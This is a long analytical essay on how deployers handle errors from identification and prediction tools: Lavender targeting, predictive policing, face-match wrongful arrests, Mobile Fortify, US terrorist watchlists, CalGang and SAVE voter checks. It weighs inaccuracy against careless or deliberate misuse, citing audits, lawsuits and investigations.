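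A 10% error rate does not by itself show indifference. Under the threshold rule, a deployer who acts on flags that are 90% correct could consider a wrongful killing up to nine times as bad as a rightful one is good. The reported 20 seconds per name are stronger evidence of indifference. With one name in ten wrong, a deployer who thought killing the wrong person was very bad would have good reason to spend much longer on each, unless it thought that further checking would find nothing or that delay would be very harmful. The officers also said the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Those deaths would have followed from correct identifications too, and at that rate the bystanders killed would far outnumber the people Lavender wrongly marked.

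The army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful. In both accounts, software helped analysts find targets. The accounts differ on how much checking followed, and a charge of indifference would have to rest on how much there was. The officers described practice from the inside but anonymously, and the army's statement of its rules does not show whether people followed them.

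## Predictive policing and face matching

US police forces have used several inaccurate tools to predict crime or identify suspects. The harm has depended less on how often the tools were wrong than on what officers did with the results. Crime forecasts that were almost never right did little damage in one New Jersey city because officers ignored them. A Chicago list that missed more than 99% of the city's homicide victims still brought extra police attention to the people on it. Police have also jailed innocent people because face searches picked out the wrong person.

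### What the tools produce

Place-based forecasting software uses records of past crimes to estimate where similar ones are likely to happen next. It relies on reported crime clustering on relatively few streets. For each shift, the software marks small boxes on a map, which officers are supposed to patrol when they have time. A wrong box mostly wastes that time, but it also sends police to a place where they may stop whoever is there.

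Person-based lists give individuals a score, usually based on arrests, age and links to other people with police records. Departments have used high scores as grounds for offering social services, visiting people at home and seeking harsher charges. Each score is tied to a named person, so a wrong one can affect that person for years.

Face matching starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a database, and gives the officer a list of candidates with the most similar faces at the top. Unless the software discards weak matches, the list will have a top candidate even if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

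Large databases make mistaken matches likely. Suppose a department sets its match threshold at a similarity score that two different people reach once in a million comparisons, and its database holds 10 million people. An average search would return ten innocent people and at most one culprit, so precision cannot be much above 9%. The innocent candidates also resemble the culprit, because the software selects for similarity. An officer who compares the photographs, or a witness who picks from a line-up, may easily repeat the software's mistake, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence than it appears.

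### Forecasts that officers ignored

Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold dozens of police departments forecasts of where crime would occur. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested the forecasts Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey (population about 54,000), between late February and mid-December 2018. Journalists had found the forecasts on an unsecured server and obtained the city's crime reports through records requests.

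Each forecast named a type of crime, a box about 500 feet across and a shift of more than 11 hours. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a forecast as correct if somebody later reported a crime of that type in the box during the shift. The journalists enlarged the boxes to 600 feet, which favoured the software. The company argued that patrols deter crime, so a box with no reported crime might mean that the police had prevented one. The journalists therefore left out the 129 forecasts whose boxes officers had visited, which left 23,631.

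| Type of crime | Forecasts made | Correct forecasts | Crimes reported | Crimes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,766 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All types forecast | 23,760 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The share of correct forecasts makes the software look worse than it was. Plainfield had 336 reported crimes of these types and received 23,760 forecasts, so even if every crime had matched a forecast of its own, only 1.4% of the forecasts would have been correct. Victims also report fewer than half of all crimes, so some forecasts that were counted as wrong may have been right. The recall of 10% is more informative but also poor, and The Markup judged the forecasts slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

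The journalists found hardly any sign that these errors hurt people in Plainfield. Officials said the department never used the forecasts to direct patrols and that the 129 visits were coincidences. None of the five arrests made inside forecast boxes could have resulted from a forecast. The Markup asked 37 other departments for an arrest that came directly from a forecast, and none could name any. In 11 departments that shared their arrest records, arrests in the boxes were no more common on days with a forecast than on days without one. However, Geolitica's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. A captain in the department could not explain the remark.

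Plainfield had paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Police captain David Guarino said the department dropped the software because it rarely, if ever, used it, and he also mentioned concerns about accuracy. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which also dropped Geolitica, had written that officers there doubted its method and felt they could make similar predictions from experience. In both places, the argument that unreliable tools are less dangerous largely held. Officers ignored the forecasts because they could see they were poor and following them would have wasted their own time.

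Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers but said it did not want the prediction code. Nobody in Plainfield appears to have misused the software, carelessly or deliberately. A department that did follow such forecasts might do more damage, because an earlier investigation by the same journalists found that in 38 places the forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

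### Chicago's list of likely victims

The Chicago Police Department began a pilot of its Strategic Subject List in March 2013. The list was meant to identify people at high risk of gun violence, as victims or offenders, but the first version of the model estimated only who was likely to be killed. It counted how many of a person's co-arrestees had later become homicide victims, and how many of those co-arrestees' own co-arrestees had. A police unit reviewed the scores and put 426 people on the list. Commanders in the city's 22 districts received the names with almost no guidance on what to do with them.

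*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, evaluated the pilot. Over the following year 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and three of them were on the list. Recall and precision were both about 0.7%. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average resident and about twice as likely as other people with arrest links to homicide victims. (The paper's discussion gives the homicide rate of that second group as 0.036%, but its own counts work out to 0.36%.) Even so, more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year.

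Saunders and colleagues estimated the effect of being listed by comparing people on the list with people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories but were not on it. This was possible because some districts had few high scorers and filled their places with lower ones, while reviewers elsewhere left high scorers off. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were about 50% more likely to have at least one contact card, the form officers fill in after a street encounter, though this may be because officers recorded a larger share of their encounters with listed people.

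The people on the list were also an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is fragile because it rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and the reported standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.2 to 6.7. It was also the only statistically significant result among the five outcomes tested. The additional street contact did not explain the higher likelihood of arrest. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects.

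Police had thus come to use a list of likely homicide victims as a source of suspects. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have improved justice by helping police find more people who had committed shootings, and they found no evidence that the programme caused additional violence. However, they counted arrests rather than convictions. A student thesis, *Patrolling the Future* (2020), found that people eligible for the pilot list were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges as similar people who were not eligible. People with earlier drug arrests accounted for the result. Police and prosecutors may have brought weaker cases against people on the list, but this is a single study and the acquittals could have other causes.

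The pilot's poor results did not end the programme. When the evaluation came out in 2016, the department announced that it was already using the fifth version of the model. According to Upturn (2017), a group that studies technology and civil rights, the police also contested the conclusion that the early version had not reduced gun violence. Newer versions may well have been better. The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. But nobody independent checked, and the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five, even though a federal grant extension set aside money for testing the fifth.

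By July 2018 the scores covered 399,412 people, because the model now scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, including people arrested for minor nonviolent offences. People who had been shot but never arrested got no score. The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a person could stay out of trouble for more than two years and keep the same score. Officers began to mention scores in arrest reports in 2015, and all sworn staff could look them up. About 16% of the people with scores in the fifth version were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the share at about 95%, and an intelligence officer believed everyone with a score was one.

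Under the Chicago police department's orders, someone who had received a warning visit because of a high score might face harsher charges if arrested again, even with no prior convictions. The misuse was mostly careless. The inspector general found bad data, poor training and no supervision of how officers used the scores, but did not report that anyone set out to wrong the people on the list.

The department shut the programme down in November 2019, a month after its federal grant ended. It had received $3.8 million to develop the models, had no plan for running them without that money, and had not obtained the algorithm from the university team that built it. The inspector general called the scores unreliable, but published that finding after the shutdown. The timing suggests that the programme ended more because of lost funding than because of poor accuracy.

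### Home visits in Pasco County

Commanders in Chicago hardly knew what to do with their list, but the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, had a clear plan for its own. Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi described it in *Targeted*, a 2020 investigation for the Tampa Bay Times. The office gave people points for their criminal histories, and analysts used the scores to choose "prolific offenders". Arrests counted even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and people's scores could rise if they often appeared in police reports, even as witnesses or victims.

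Deputies then visited these people's homes repeatedly, usually without a warrant or evidence of a particular crime, and questioned them and their relatives. In about five years the programme covered almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies visited one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in less than five months. They also cited families for overgrown grass and missing house numbers. A former deputy told the reporters that the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued.

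The sheriff's office said its use of data reduced bias, and pointed to a fall in burglaries and thefts. McGrory and Bedi found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the largest nearby police jurisdictions. That comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the visits prevented much crime.

Four residents sued in 2021 with the help of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. In a December 2024 settlement, the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and agreed not to bring the programme back. The case was about the visits, and the accuracy of the office's predictions did not affect the outcome. A family had the same right to refuse deputies entry whether or not its son was likely to steal a car.

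If the former deputy's account is right, Pasco County is the clearest case of deliberate misuse among these programmes, because deputies meant the visits to be a burden. With more accurate scores, deputies would have visited different homes, but the visits would still have been unlawful. Better scores might also have made the programme easier to defend in public.

### How a flag creates its own evidence

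In Chicago and Pasco County, the scores depended partly on records that the police produced. This can create a feedback loop in which a flag leads officers to stop or visit someone, they write a report or make an arrest, and the new record raises that person's score the next time the model runs.

The loop can hide an error. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year, which the police discover only by patrolling. A department sends six patrols to the first neighbourhood and four to the second, and each patrol finds five offences. The records now contain 30 offences in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second. A model trained on them will forecast 60% of drug crime in the first, and if the department divides its patrols accordingly, it will record the same figures every year. If it instead sends eight of the ten patrols to whichever neighbourhood has the most recorded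 crime, the gap will widen to 40 offences against 10. The forecasts would look accurate when checked against the police's own records, even though both neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug crime.

The same thing can happen to a person. Someone wrongly flagged as dangerous meets the police more often and is more likely to be arrested for something minor, which makes the original flag look correct. This weakens the argument that deployers will notice errors and stop, because using the system hides its errors.

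It is harder to say how strong the loop has been in practice. It should be weaker for crimes that victims report themselves, such as burglary, than for drug offences. Plainfield had too few patrols in forecast boxes to test it. In Chicago, being on the list increased recorded contact with police, but the increase in arrests of all kinds was not statistically significant. The link from arrests back to scores is better documented. The Chicago Office of Inspector General noted that a person's score could rest on an arrest that led to an acquittal or no charge, and that separating arrests from convictions would have lowered or removed some people's scores. The fifth version also used gang affiliation, which came from flawed police records.

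Few departments kept the records needed to find out. Of the 38 departments in the Geolitica investigation, only Plainfield supplied more than one or two days of data on where officers had patrolled.

### Arrests after a face match

A wrong face match can put an innocent person in jail within days. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother, at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. According to the Fargo broadcaster WDAY, police had run a face search on footage of the suspect, and a detective concluded from Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs that she was the same woman. She spent more than five months in jail. Bank records that existed before the arrest, but that nobody had asked for, eventually showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes, and prosecutors dropped the case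 on Christmas Eve.

Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, Florida, was wrongly arrested in a search for someone who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He is suing the city, two individuals and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which gives Dillon's side, accuses police of letting an "error-prone" system "stand in for an investigation". Such arrests can be expensive even for people who are later cleared. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) investigated a Jacksonville arrest that cost an innocent man $45,000 and found failures at nearly every step.

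A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and on November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports Meredith's view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody has committed a crime.

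The judge also held that the detective could not, at this stage, claim qualified immunity, a rule that protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so no court has yet found that the detective relied on the match alone, and he may still win. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's decision. If they do, an officer who arrests the wrong person on a match alone could be sued personally for damages over a mistake that used to have almost no consequences for the police.

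According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence department already had a policy against what he says happened to him. The policy treats face matches only as leads and does not allow officers to identify a suspect from a match alone. The AI Incident Database's *Jason Vernau* page also connects the department with a January 2025 entry on at least eight people harmed when officers across the country relied on uncorroborated matches.

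In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested on a Maryland warrant, as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match. Fourteen is a minimum because the count omits people who plead guilty or never learn about the search. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to arrests.

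There is no good evidence in any of these cases that officers wanted to arrest an innocent person. They had a real crime to solve and gained little by charging the wrong person, so the misuse looks careless. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) connects police reliance on AI with "cognitive surrender", the habit of accepting a machine's answer in place of one's own judgment. Incentives probably contribute too, since asking a bank for records takes an officer's time, but the person arrested is the one who spends months in jail. Under the threshold rule for deployers who do not bear the harm from errors, such an officer will check too little even without ill will.

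### Mobile Fortify and matches treated as proof

A police department that calls a match a lead at least accepts that it may be wrong. US immigration officers have used an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces in the street and search government databases for a match. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told the news site 404 Media that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer could disregard evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was a foreigner.

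The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has defended Mobile Fortify as a lawful tool for accurately confirming identity and immigration status. The department says the app uses a deliberately high matching threshold, searches only limited immigration data, and does not collect pictures from social media. A high threshold should make wrong matches rarer, but it does not address Thompson's complaint about what officers do when a match conflicts with other evidence.

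In January 2026, 404 Media reported court testimony about a woman whom immigration officers had detained in Oregon. An officer scanned her face twice with the app, which returned two different names, so at least one was wrong. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

If Thompson described the policy correctly, it goes further than the carelessness in Fargo or Florence. A detective who fails to ask for bank records may not know that a match is wrong, but an officer who sets aside a birth certificate has a reason to doubt the match and is allowed to ignore it. That is close to the conduct of an error-indifferent deployer, even if the officers sincerely believe in the app. However, the evidence is one legislator's report of what officials said, and it does not show how often officers have overridden proof of citizenship.

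Immigration enforcement also uses predictions about drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a Border Patrol programme, first reported by the Associated Press, that searches records from number-plate cameras for "suspicious" travel patterns and flags cars for officers to pull over. It also describes a woman's road trip across several states in September 2025. An officer pulled her over and then told her that her driving pattern had been flagged as "suspicious". Smugglers are rare among drivers, and most people who drive an unusual route have an ordinary reason for it, so most flags are probably wrong. But each stop takes officers only a few minutes.

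### What police say in their defence

Police usually answer criticism of face matching by saying that a match only tells them where to look. In a Cleveland murder case, a Clearview AI search returned "multiple photos of multiple people", among them a man named Tolbert. The ACLU of Ohio accuses police of concealing the search from the judge when they applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home (*ACLU Ohio files amicus brief*). Prosecutors replied that the match was one part of a larger investigation and that ordinary detective work supported it, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Clearview warns that its reports are not admissible in court.

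The defence is reasonable where the detective work is independent of the match. A search with 9% precision can be very useful to an investigator who has no other names, provided that phone records or an alibi then rule out the innocent candidates. Police also have no reason to publicise searches that led nowhere, and the known cases are those where the checking failed. But a judge can hardly assess whether other evidence supports a match if the police do not disclose the match.

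Some forces do report very few errors. London's Metropolitan Police uses live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. For the year to September 2025, it reported scanning more than three million faces, with ten false alerts and 962 arrests. Even if only the alerts that led to arrests are counted as correct, about 99% of alerts were correct. The force said no false alert led to an arrest. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which is a reason for concern, although ten cases are too few to estimate the size of any bias.

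These are the force's own figures, and they come from an easier task than the one in Fargo. The cameras are good, the list is much shorter than a national database of photographs, and the person is standing in front of an officer who can ask for identification, so police discover an error within minutes. Lipps was more than a thousand miles from the detective who identified her, and nobody compared the dates of the crimes with her bank records until December.

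## Watchlists and gang databases

Angela Lipps got out of jail after someone compared her bank records with the dates of the crimes. People on a government watchlist rarely get that kind of check. Officials usually refuse to confirm that a person is listed, let alone show the evidence, so an entry based on a weak suspicion can last for years. Every agency that receives the entry can impose its own penalty.

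Agents and analysts chose the names on most of these lists without AI, although software has long checked travellers against them. The lists are still relevant to AI because the same institutions receive the output of a system that nominates or matches people, and there is already a record of how they treat mistakes.

### How a name gets onto the terrorist watchlist

The US terrorist watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset, dates from 2003. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies nominate people for it, according to *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). If the suspected link is to international terrorism, the National Counterterrorism Center reviews the nomination and keeps the underlying intelligence in a larger classified database. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024)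 gives a figure of about 2.5 million identities in that database in October 2020. The FBI handles purely domestic cases alone. In both cases, the FBI's Threat Screening Center then accepts or rejects the name.

The usual standard for putting someone on the watchlist is reasonable suspicion that they are engaged in terrorism, preparing for it or helping it. US police need about the same level of suspicion to stop somebody briefly in the street, and more to make an arrest. The government's 2013 guidance, which leaked the following year, ruled out hunches but did not require concrete facts, and it allowed agencies to keep someone on the list after a court had acquitted them of terrorism. The watchlist also has a category called "exceptions" for people who do not meet this standard but have some connection to a suspect.

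In a 2014 court case, the government disclosed that agencies had made 468,749 watchlist nominations in the previous fiscal year and that reviewers had rejected about 1% of them. The low rejection rate could mean either that agencies nominate carefully or that the review is light.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published the latest official count in January 2025. Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul* gives the total as more than one million people, about 6,000 of them Americans. The higher figure in CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* probably counts records rather than people, since the board found about 1.8 million records for 1.1 million people.

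### What a listing does

The penalty depends on which part of the watchlist a person is in. GAO describes these penalties for "US persons", meaning citizens, nationals and permanent residents.

| Part of the watchlist | Standard | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | Reasonable suspicion, plus a threat of a violent terrorist act | No flights to, from, within or over the United States |
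| Selectee and Expanded Selectee Lists | Reasonable suspicion, plus secret criteria for the Selectee List | Extra searches at airports, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Reasonable suspicion | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or of entry to the country |
| Exceptions | A connection to a suspect | Loss of fast-track screening; closer immigration checks for permanent residents |

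Agencies also check the watchlist when people apply for passports, security clearances or transport workers' credentials, or try to buy guns. A listing does not automatically disqualify anyone, but the official making the decision sees it.

Local police also see watchlist data. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), an officer who checks a driver's name during a traffic stop may see a possible match and an instruction to call the Threat Screening Center, which confirms or rules out the match. The officer is supposed to approach with caution and not tell the driver about the possible match. Some foreign governments and private organisations also receive the data. The US government disclosed in 2019, during a lawsuit over the list, that more than 1,400 private bodies had access, including police forces at universities and hospitals.

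None of these users has to assess the evidence again. An analyst may list someone on a suspicion the analyst considers just strong enough to justify an airport search. That listing may then lead to a tense roadside stop or a refused citizenship application, and the officials involved may never learn how weak the evidence was.

### Asking to get off

A traveller who has trouble at an airport or border can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme (DHS TRIP). GAO counted roughly 20,000 complaints from US persons between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 involved the watchlist. The rest had other causes, such as random selection for a search, so most people who suspect they are on the list are probably wrong.

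Of those 289 people, 21 were not on the watchlist and had been mistaken for somebody who was. The government removed 88 of the other 268, moved nine to a less severe list, and made no change for 171. About a third of the listed people who complained were removed, which is a high share for a list with such serious effects.

That share isn't an error rate for the whole watchlist, because people who complain may have better cases than people who don't, and somebody who belonged on the list in 2015 may no longer belong there. But the removals show that many entries failed review, and that the review came only after a complaint.

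US persons refused boarding because of the No Fly List can ask the government whether they are on it. The government will tell them, and will also give reasons where it thinks it can. Nine people asked for reasons during the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had downgraded one of them and the other eight were still waiting.

### Why mistakes last

An official can add a name to a watchlist with little effort or risk, but removing one can end the official's career if that person later carries out an attack. The FBI had investigated Omar Mateen before he killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in June 2016, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Screening Database* (2016) notes that he was reportedly on the watchlist during the investigation. He was no longer on it when he attacked. Officials get no credit for removing a harmless person, so even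 a tiny chance that the person is dangerous is a reason to keep the name on the list.

A mistaken listing does not become apparent over time. If a man on the No Fly List never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless, or the list may have stopped him. Officials hear about the attackers they missed, but they have no comparable way to learn which of the people they listed were innocent. A listed man could often explain himself, but only if he knew what he was accused of.

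A list becomes less accurate as it ages if wrong entries are removed more slowly than correct ones. Suppose agencies add 100,000 people a year and 5% of them are mistakes. Each year 10% of the correctly listed people come off the list because they die, go to prison or leave their group. Only 5% of the wrongly listed come off, because nothing happens in their lives to prompt a review. The list will eventually settle at 950,000 correct entries and 100,000 wrong ones. Mistakes then make up about 9.5% of the list, even though they are still only 5% of new entries.

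Regular reviews would help, and the Threat Screening Center is supposed to review US persons twice a year. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations, including that the center monitor whether it does these reviews on time and that the National Counterterrorism Center start reviewing its own nominations of US persons annually. The agencies that commented agreed with all the recommendations addressed to them, and by August they had completed one.

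### Three lawsuits

In November 2004 an FBI agent misread a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List by mistake. Agents had to tick the lists that a person should *not* be on, and he ticked the ones he wanted her on. In January 2005 police handcuffed Ibrahim at San Francisco airport, when she was using a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. She flew out the next day. The US government then revoked her visa, and she could not return to finish her studies in person.

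Ibrahim sued in 2006. The agent did not learn of his mistake until her lawyers questioned him in 2013, almost nine years after he made it. By then the government conceded that she posed no threat, but it still fought the case and invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence on national security grounds. In January 2014 a federal judge, William Alsup, ordered agencies to search their records and correct the error wherever it appeared. Alsup compared derogatory information in the watchlist to a bad credit report that never goes away, because other databases copy it. Ibrahim's lawyers, who had taken the case without charging her, asked for nearly $4 million in fees and expenses, far more than most people on the list could afford to spend on correcting such an error.

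In *Tanzin v. Tanvir*, three Muslim men, Muhammad Tanvir, Jameel Algibhah and Naveed Shinwari, alleged that FBI agents put or kept them on the No Fly List because they refused to inform on their religious communities. Tanvir said he gave up long-distance trucking because he could no longer fly home after deliveries. If the allegations are true, the suspicion of terrorism was a pretext, and better intelligence about the men would not have protected them.

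No court decided whether they are true. In 2015, shortly before a hearing, the government told the men that it knew of no reason why they could not fly. They continued to seek damages, and in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act allows people to seek damages from federal officials personally. That ruling could have made a retaliatory listing expensive for the agent responsible. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court denied the men damages. It held that the agents had qualified immunity because reasonable agents in their position would not have known that they were burdening the men's religion.

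The government has also tried to end lawsuits by taking the plaintiff off the list. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, learned in 2010 that he was on the No Fly List, according to the ACLU. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) recounts his allegation that two FBI agents at the US embassy in Sudan offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It promised not to list him again based on "currently available information".

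The Supreme Court unanimously found that promise too weak. *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (Howe, 2024) explains that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to resume. Otherwise, the defendant could start again once the case was over. The promise did not cover new information about similar conduct, and Fikre still did not know what he had done to get listed. The judgment was "a provisional one" (quoted in The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case*), and the government could still win by showing more. In August 2025, another appeals court relied on the ruling to revive the claims of a former airman who was no longer on the list (Law360, *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*).

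### California's gang database

CalGang, a database that California police forces share, had the same weaknesses, but its contents were much less secret, so an outsider could measure them. Police could generally add a person who met two criteria from a list that included tattoos, clothing and being seen with known gang members. One wrong entry could lead to others, because friends seen with a wrongly listed man then met the last of these criteria.

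The California State Auditor examined the system in 2016, when it listed more than 150,000 people. Auditors checked the evidence behind 100 people's records at four agencies. The agencies could not justify listing 13 of the 100, and 131 of the 563 criteria (23%) that officers had recorded for the group lacked adequate support. Four agencies are too few to give an error rate for the state, but these entries failed to meet even the low standard set by the police's own rules.

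The auditors also found 42 people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when police added them. The database listed 28 of them as having admitted to being gang members. Most were presumably teenagers or adults whose birth dates had been mistyped, an error that a simple automatic check would have caught. Police were supposed to delete people after five years without a new qualifying contact, but more than 600 records had later deletion dates, many of them over a century away. Los Angeles and Santa Ana also failed to give many of the minors they listed the proper notice required by state law.

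The audit led to two laws. The first, in 2016, extended to adults the right to be notified of a listing and let people challenge it in court. The second, in 2017, gave the state's Department of Justice control of the database and required it to write new rules. In 2020, prosecutors charged several Los Angeles officers with falsifying the cards on which they recorded street encounters, including by falsely claiming that people had admitted gang membership. The state attorney general then barred other agencies from using Los Angeles's records, which made up about a quarter of the roughly 78,000 in the system at the time.

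By then, CalGang had shrunk by almost half in four years. Some of that was overdue deletion, and a smaller list isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, police removed tens of thousands of entries once people outside the police could inspect them. Such inspection could miss falsification of the kind alleged, because an auditor who finds a completed card in the file will count the entry as supported.

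### When software does the matching

In spring 2025, US immigration officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students through the FBI's national crime database. They got around 6,400 matches, then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their right to study. The search did not need AI. Many matches were to the right person but for something trivial, such as a traffic offence or a dismissed charge. Officials had searched for people with a police record, but they treated the results as a list of people who should lose their status.

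The government reversed the terminations within weeks, after students had won dozens of court orders, whereas Ibrahim waited nine years. The search was hardly more accurate than a watchlist, but the students' universities told them about the terminations almost at once. Because they could see the accusation, they could show a judge that a charge had not led to a conviction, and together they quickly made the search hard for the government to maintain.

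Voters face similar matching. SAVE is a federal system that agencies have long used to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. The League of Women Voters (2026), which is suing the government, says officials connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload entire voter rolls to look for noncitizens. The Texas Tribune reported that seven states with about 35 million registered voters had found roughly 4,200 supposed noncitizens this way.

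Some of the voters whom SAVE flagged as noncitizens were citizens, including all three in Duval County, Texas. In Travis County, the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of the 97 people flagged, according to The Washington Times (2026), so at most a third of those flags were right. beSpacific's *A Federal Tool to Check Voter Citizenship Keeps Making Mistakes* summarises an investigation that found the system often missed that immigrants had become citizens, and that the Department of Homeland Security had to send corrections to at least five states. The official in charge of SAVE acknowledged that it cannot always find the latest citizenship information. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Forces DOJ Lawyer to Admit* reports that a Justice Department lawyer agreed in court that "high error rate" was a "fair statement" about the government's lists of noncitizens.

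Noncitizens are so rare on voter rolls that even a tiny false positive rate can make many flags wrong. If half of the 4,200 flags were mistakes, SAVE would have wrongly flagged only 6 in 100,000 voters. But a wrongly flagged citizen who missed the notification letter could lose the right to cast a regular ballot.

Software also makes it easy to reuse a list, or the data behind it, for a new purpose. The Transportation Security Administration collects passengers' details to compare them with the watchlist. *How TSA passenger screening became an immigration enforcement tool* (Figueroa, 2026) reports on records of a formal agreement that expands how immigration officers can use that data. A traveller who gave a name and birth date for a terrorism check may now face an immigration check, based on immigration records that may contain mistakes.

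The meaning of a flag can also change. In 2025 the Trump administration designated several drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. Within a month of starting to look for the groups' members, the National Counterterrorism Center added more than 21,000 people to its classified database, according to ODNI's *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025). According to a projection in Giaritelli's *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* (2026), border officers were on course to meet 12,292 "known or suspected terrorists" in 2026, about 16 times as many as before.

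A former Border Patrol official told The Washington Times (2025) that part of the early increase came from relatives of cartel members, who used to cross "without much fanfare" and now trigger an alert. The matches may be accurate, and some of these people may be dangerous, but a local officer who sees a terrorism alert cannot tell whether it concerns a bomb-maker or a cartel member's relative. Tricia Bacon of American University pointed out in The Washington Times (2025) that the government already tracked cartel members as criminals and should have detected them anyway.

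An AI system that nominated people would worsen these problems mainly by reducing the work each nomination takes. If reviewers already accept about 99% of the nominations human analysts send them, they are unlikely to look more closely when they receive ten times as many. A score from a complicated model would also be harder to contest than a wrongly ticked box, because Ibrahim's lawyers could at least show the error to the agent who made it.

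### The agencies' defence

Security agencies accept wrong entries because missing an attacker can be catastrophic. The threshold rule justifies this up to a point. If stopping an attack is worth $1 billion and an extra airport search costs an innocent traveller $100 in time and distress, an agency that cared about the traveller's loss as much as its own would still search anyone with more than about a 1 in 10 million chance of being an attacker whom the search would stop. Nearly all the people it searched would be innocent, even though it was not indifferent to them.

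If a flying ban costs an innocent person $500,000 over several years, the same calculation requires a chance of about 1 in 2,000. The government accepts the principle, since the No Fly List has a stricter standard than the rest of the watchlist. But it applies the principle less consistently to permanent residents, who can lose the chance of citizenship over an entry that meets only the basic standard.

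The government also has real reasons for secrecy. According to GAO, the government says that telling people they are listed could reveal sources and methods, and could lead suspects to change their behaviour or destroy evidence. This is a good argument for not alerting someone under active investigation. It is much weaker when an airline has already turned the person away, and it hardly applies to a clerical error like the one in Ibrahim's case.

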